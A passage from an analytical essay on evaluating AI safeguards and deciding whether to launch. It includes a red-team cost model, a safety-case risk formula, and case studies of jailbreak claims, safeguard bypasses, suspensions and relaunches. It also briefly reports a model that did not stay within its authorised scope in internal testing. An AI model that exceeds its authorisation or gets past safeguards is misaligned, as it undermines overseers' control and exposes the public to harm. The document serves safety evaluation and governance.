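Showing that these attackers had at most a 10% chance of success would take about 27,000 hours of testing without a successful attack, or about $4 million at $150 an hour. The developer can't reasonably pay for that, so the argument has to depend partly on the testers being much better than the attackers. If one hour of the testers' work is equivalent to 30 hours of the attackers', 1,000 hours of testing is enough. That ratio is a judgement, although the developer could check it by having some beginners attack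 an older version of the system alongside the experts.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model may score low on a test of dangerous tasks because it cannot help with them or because its safeguards stop it from helping. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because the right decision depends on the two together.

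| | Safeguards hold in tests | Safeguards often fail in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model shows no dangerous ability without them | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Model shows dangerous ability without them | May be safe to offer as a hosted service with restrictions. The weights should stay private. | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

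The result without safeguards approximates the worst case, in which somebody steals the weights or finds a universal jailbreak. The result with safeguards is a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because people will keep finding new jailbreaks.

The unprotected version must have no active safeguards, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Bowen and colleagues found that some of Meta's published cybersecurity tests used models that were described as having no guardrails but still refused requests. In early 2025, OpenAI's report on o1 covered both the protected and unprotected versions, while Google's on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model and Anthropic's reports covered only a version that seldom refused.

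Developers may worry that publishing detailed results would show criminals which models are worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues suggest giving the full results to approved government bodies and publishing at least whether the model crossed each danger threshold.

### From test results to a safety case

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer can use these results to estimate risk. It concerns beginners with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

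*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, and the difference is the extra risk from releasing it.

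The calculation represents safeguards as time the attacker loses evading them. If an attacker needs eight weeks to get and use 80 answers from an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards to get those answers adds 12 weeks, then the attacker can do as much in 20 weeks with the protected assistant as in eight with the unprotected one.

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, each attacker spends 20 weeks, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. All the numbers are invented.

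| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $400 million | $60 million |
| Extra risk from the assistant | None | $380 million | $40 million |

If the developer limits extra risk to $50 million, the protected assistant passes. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the extra risk doubles to $80 million and the assistant fails, even though the test results are the same.

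#### Which inputs are measured?

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Measured by red-teamers, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Partly measured in a separate test, with expert judgement about illegal methods that testers can't try |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and the number of requests an attacker makes | Judged by experts using tests of the model's abilities |
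| Chance of success without the assistant | Judged by experts |
| Number of attempts, time that attackers will spend, and damage per success | Judged by experts |

To measure evasion time, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 against what the unprotected model would give. The red-teamers may choose the easiest requests first, which real attackers often couldn't do. When the system would have banned a red-teamer, the developer adds the estimated delay from a ban to that red-teamer's time and lets the work continue. Red-teamers should be paid for success and own no shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer the launch to go ahead.

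Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that developers can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts is fixed. A capable assistant might encourage more people to try, so a cautious developer would choose a number well above the current estimate. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

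The calculation supports one part of a larger argument. The developer must also show that the assistant can't add serious risk in some other way, that the tested safeguards match the released ones or are weaker, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The AI Security Institute has published a template with questions to help developers assemble this kind of evidence.

The developer in the example also promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. To check whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after launch. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to reach the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A month would be far too slow for harm that takes only a few days of help, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

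## Deciding whether to launch

A safety case produces an estimate of risk, which somebody has to accept or reject. In the invented example, doubling the expected number of attacks, which nobody had measured, turned a pass into a failure. The people who decide need to know which inputs are measurements and which are guesses, and need time to challenge the guesses.

### What the file should contain

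A reviewer should be able to check the whole argument from one file, without relying on the team that built the safeguards to explain it.

| Part of the file | What it contains | What should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The specification, the date the developer fixed it, and every later change | Somebody loosened a limit after the results came in |
| Configuration | The versions of the model, classifiers, system prompt and tools that each group of users will get | The tested version differs from the release version |
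| Ability without safeguards | Results from an unprotected copy | The copy still refused some requests |
| Attacks | Hours, attempts, the testers' level of access, and every success, including repaired ones | A success above the failure level, or a repair that nobody has attacked |
| Burden | The share of harmless requests blocked, overall and in the professions most affected | A rate above the limit |
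| Outside testers | Their conclusions in their own words, and what they had no time to test | They never had access to the final version |
| Repair plan | Who is on call, and how quickly they can apply a temporary block | Nobody has tried the off switch |
| Open problems | Each unresolved finding, with an owner and a deadline | A serious finding without an owner |

The date the requirement was set matters most when a result is close. If a jailbreak gets the invented chatbot to answer 31 of the 40 confidential questions, one over the limit of 30, somebody will probably suggest that the limit should have been 32.

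Outside testers' findings are harder to soften when they are quoted than when they are summarized. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 quotes UK AISI's conclusions about the model's hacking abilities, including the attacks it failed to complete.

### Who reviews it

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A company with this arrangement should require leaders who reject a recommendation to send the board their written reasons before the launch, while the board can still object.

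OpenAI also has outsiders run independent evaluations and review how the company measures and interprets risk, and it has outside specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. A review of methods could reveal, for example, that an automated grader has been missing a quarter of successful attacks.

Reviewers should also check whether the safety requirements have changed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. A team that is behind schedule could easily persuade itself that an adjustment won't increase overall risk, so people outside the team should make that judgment.

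### Four possible decisions

The developer can launch as planned, launch with wider blocking, restrict the release to some users, or delay.

Wider blocking is suitable when the developer knows which topics the safeguards fail on. For example, if the chatbot's safeguards fail only on questions about viruses, the developer can send all such questions to a weaker model. But the jailbreak may also fool the classifier that recognises the topic, so testers have to attack the wider block before the developer relies on it.

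In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi defends Fable 5's broad blocking. The model's safeguards sent users to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time, and he argues that the practical alternative was to use Opus 4.8 all the time. His argument is convincing for most customers but less so for biologists.

A restricted release suits a model whose dangerous abilities are also valuable to people the developer can vet. The risk then depends on how well the developer vets them and how secure their accounts are. Delay makes sense if the developer can't tell why the safeguards failed, or if the failure affects every configuration. The developer should say how it will use the time, because waiting alone won't make the system harder to attack.

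Whatever the decision, the file should list the events that would reopen it, including a jailbreak above the failure level; a change to the model, its safeguards or its tools; new evidence that the model helps attackers more than the developer thought; and safeguards blocking too many customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the next version partly as a response to complaints about safeguards and data retention.

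### Claude Fable 5, from launch to return

#### The evidence on 9 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners on the same day. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The model needed strong safeguards. In tests on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, the model with its safeguards off produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88%). Opus 4.8 did so in 9%.

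Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers would detect cyber tasks and route them to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 would give attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark on exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine, after 27 turns on average. This is good evidence about attackers who don't disguise their requests, but Anthropic's argument depended on red-teaming for those who do.

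The results below come from Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and from SC Media's report of further figures released by Anthropic.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| External bounty with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on specific tasks | Equally skilled people might still need only 333 hours on average to find a universal one |
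| Automated attacks lasting up to 400 turns, which could back up after a block | 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 | Most of the tasks were simple |
| Harmful requests in a single message, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none | The attacks were static |
| A brief first test by UK AISI | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | The institute had not finished |

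UK AISI's result deserved the most attention because its expert testers had made progress in a short time, and their colleagues had eventually broken every earlier system they tested. Anthropic answered that probably nobody can prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. To help, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

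On that reasoning, the speed of detection matters as much as the hours of testing, but the launch post includes no figure for it. Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but did not say what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. The launch was still defensible, given the wide blocking and the large improvement over Opus 4.8, though a more cautious reviewer might have waited for UK AISI to finish.

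#### A public jailbreak claim

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and published screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also said the method had only got the model to continue after a refusal, and had left the separate classifiers in place.

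The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic counts training the model to refuse among Fable 5's safeguards, so somebody who overcomes a refusal has defeated one layer of defence, even if the classifiers still block anything dangerous. But Anthropic reserved the word "jailbreak" for a method that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with serious harm. If Anthropic described the screenshots accurately, they didn't show a jailbreak under that definition. Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, also said that a wider review of recent use had found no successful attempt to get dangerous content.

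#### The Amazon report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and the US government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to impose export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

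The order took effect immediately. The controls also covered Mythos 5, probably because a user who gets past all of Fable 5's safeguards is using the same model. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

An official told Axios that another company's claim of a jailbreak had alarmed the administration, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The government's best argument is that if important systems have weaknesses a new model could find, a short delay gives defenders time to repair them, even if the known jailbreak is minor. But this argument applied from the day the model launched, and it would have been more persuasive as a reason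 to delay the launch than to withdraw the model three days later.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It warned that recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

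Some observers, including Brown (2026) in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought the order looked like retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not make this accusation outright. The earlier dispute makes retaliation possible, but the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, and the timing fits either explanation.

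#### Did the jailbreak matter?

Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), appeared on 30 June. It says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also says, as the first statement did not, that Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

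Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar verdict. She called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for defence (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026). She said Anthropic had sent her the report but wasn't paying her. She wasn't neutral, as she had signed an open letter against the export controls, but her view was common among security specialists. Techzine, otherwise critical of Anthropic, also considered the bypass minor at most.

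The comparison with weaker models shows that attackers gained little from the results in the report, but not how much they could have gained by using the same technique on a harder target. Testers could find out by trying the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account describes only the comparison on the reported vulnerabilities.

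Anthropic also placed the behaviour in the safety margin, among tasks that it blocks only out of caution. That classification fits the search for simple vulnerabilities, but it fits the demonstration code less well, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The safeguard had failed to do this, even though the result was harmless.

Most of this record comes from Anthropic, including the description of Amazon's findings. An account from Amazon would help outsiders judge how far its researchers tried to take the technique.

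#### Can a government ask for complete resistance?

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the clearing house planned under the June executive order, and that the company had known a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder inferred that the government might be demanding "unhackable" models before they could be sold abroad, though these are not an official's words.

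If officials did want safeguards that nobody could get around, no current developer could comply. Anthropic said in its statement that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company today, and that universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 would probably appear eventually. Evidence from other systems supports this.

The more than 100 security specialists and executives who signed the open letter also argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. They said the controls took tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. These points support lifting the controls, but they are in tension with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

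A government could accept that no model can resist every attack and still conclude that some models are too dangerous to release. If a model could help a beginner start a pandemic, even one lasting jailbreak might be unacceptable, in which case the model should stay private. The government should then base the limit on what the model can do. Requiring perfect safeguards would also keep the model off the market, since no developer can provide them, but it would encourage developers to claim security they don't have.

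#### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

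The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to new or adapted ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats both claims without an independent measurement.

If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the fix now interrupts programmers more often to prevent something that a much weaker model would do for anyone. The fix is easier to justify if the technique could also have worked on harder targets, which is another reason to run that test.

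Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had suspended a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly. That would be important evidence in Anthropic's favour, but it would be more convincing if CAISI reported it directly, with the tests and results.

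As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared severity scale. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. Techzine objected that Anthropic was helping to write rules for its competitors, and noted OpenAI's absence from the group. It also reported that OpenAI, apparently worried by the dispute, had chosen a staggered release for GPT-5.6.

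### GPT-6 Astra and reviews at each stage

OpenAI made more of its difficult decisions about GPT-6 Astra before the launch. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also expanded automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use during development.

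On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company began releasing it gradually two days later, but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it has the same weakness. The general version contains abilities that its safeguards have to withhold, so OpenAI also needs evidence that a determined user can't reach them. Limiting official access to a few testers doesn't provide that evidence.

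The larger difference is when the reviews happen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, allows for risk assessments during development, before deployment and after release. These assessments draw on tests, outside experts, experience with released models and investigations of serious incidents. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews at each stage.

An early review is easier to act on because the company hasn't yet promised customers a launch date. When there are several reviews, though, each group of reviewers may assume the previous one dealt with the difficult question. A late change to a classifier could then reach customers with several approvals but without being tested, so the final review should start from the release version rather than from earlier approvals.

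OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This could have happened with no attacker present. A system that resists every jailbreak can still take actions that nobody approved, so the file needs separate evidence that the system stays within its authorised scope.

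### Three errors to avoid

The first error is to test a configuration that doesn't ship. Within two days of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had altered a safeguard against helping rival AI developers, and by 1 July it had introduced a new cyber classifier. By then, the system that the bounty had tested for 1,000 hours was no longer on sale. The new classifier blocks more, so it is probably at least as hard to get past, but retraining can undo an earlier repair. Anthropic could test the new classifier by repeating the bounty's successful attacks and paying for a shorter round of new ones.

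Another error is to launch without deciding what level of failure would require action. Anthropic acknowledged after the suspension that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to act. Before launch, a developer could promise, for example, to switch off a function within 24 hours if a single jailbreak gets the model to complete at least three of 20 confidential attack tasks that no widely available model can do. These numbers are illustrative, and a stricter limit might be right for biology. With a rule like this, Anthropic and the government could have spent the weekend after 12 June running the 20 tasks, already knowing what the result would mean.

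The last error is to treat a jailbreak as proof that a model is either dangerous or harmless. The government withdrew a model from all its users over a technique whose known results were minor. Anthropic relied heavily on the fact that weaker models could match those results, which didn't show what the technique could do on other tasks. When a developer receives a jailbreak report, it should reproduce the jailbreak, compare the result with what other tools can do, and then try the technique on the most dangerous tasks in its specification. If those attempts fail, the model can stay on sale while the team repairs the classifier. If they succeed, the developer should block the affected function that day, even if the original report contained nothing worse than a textbook bug.
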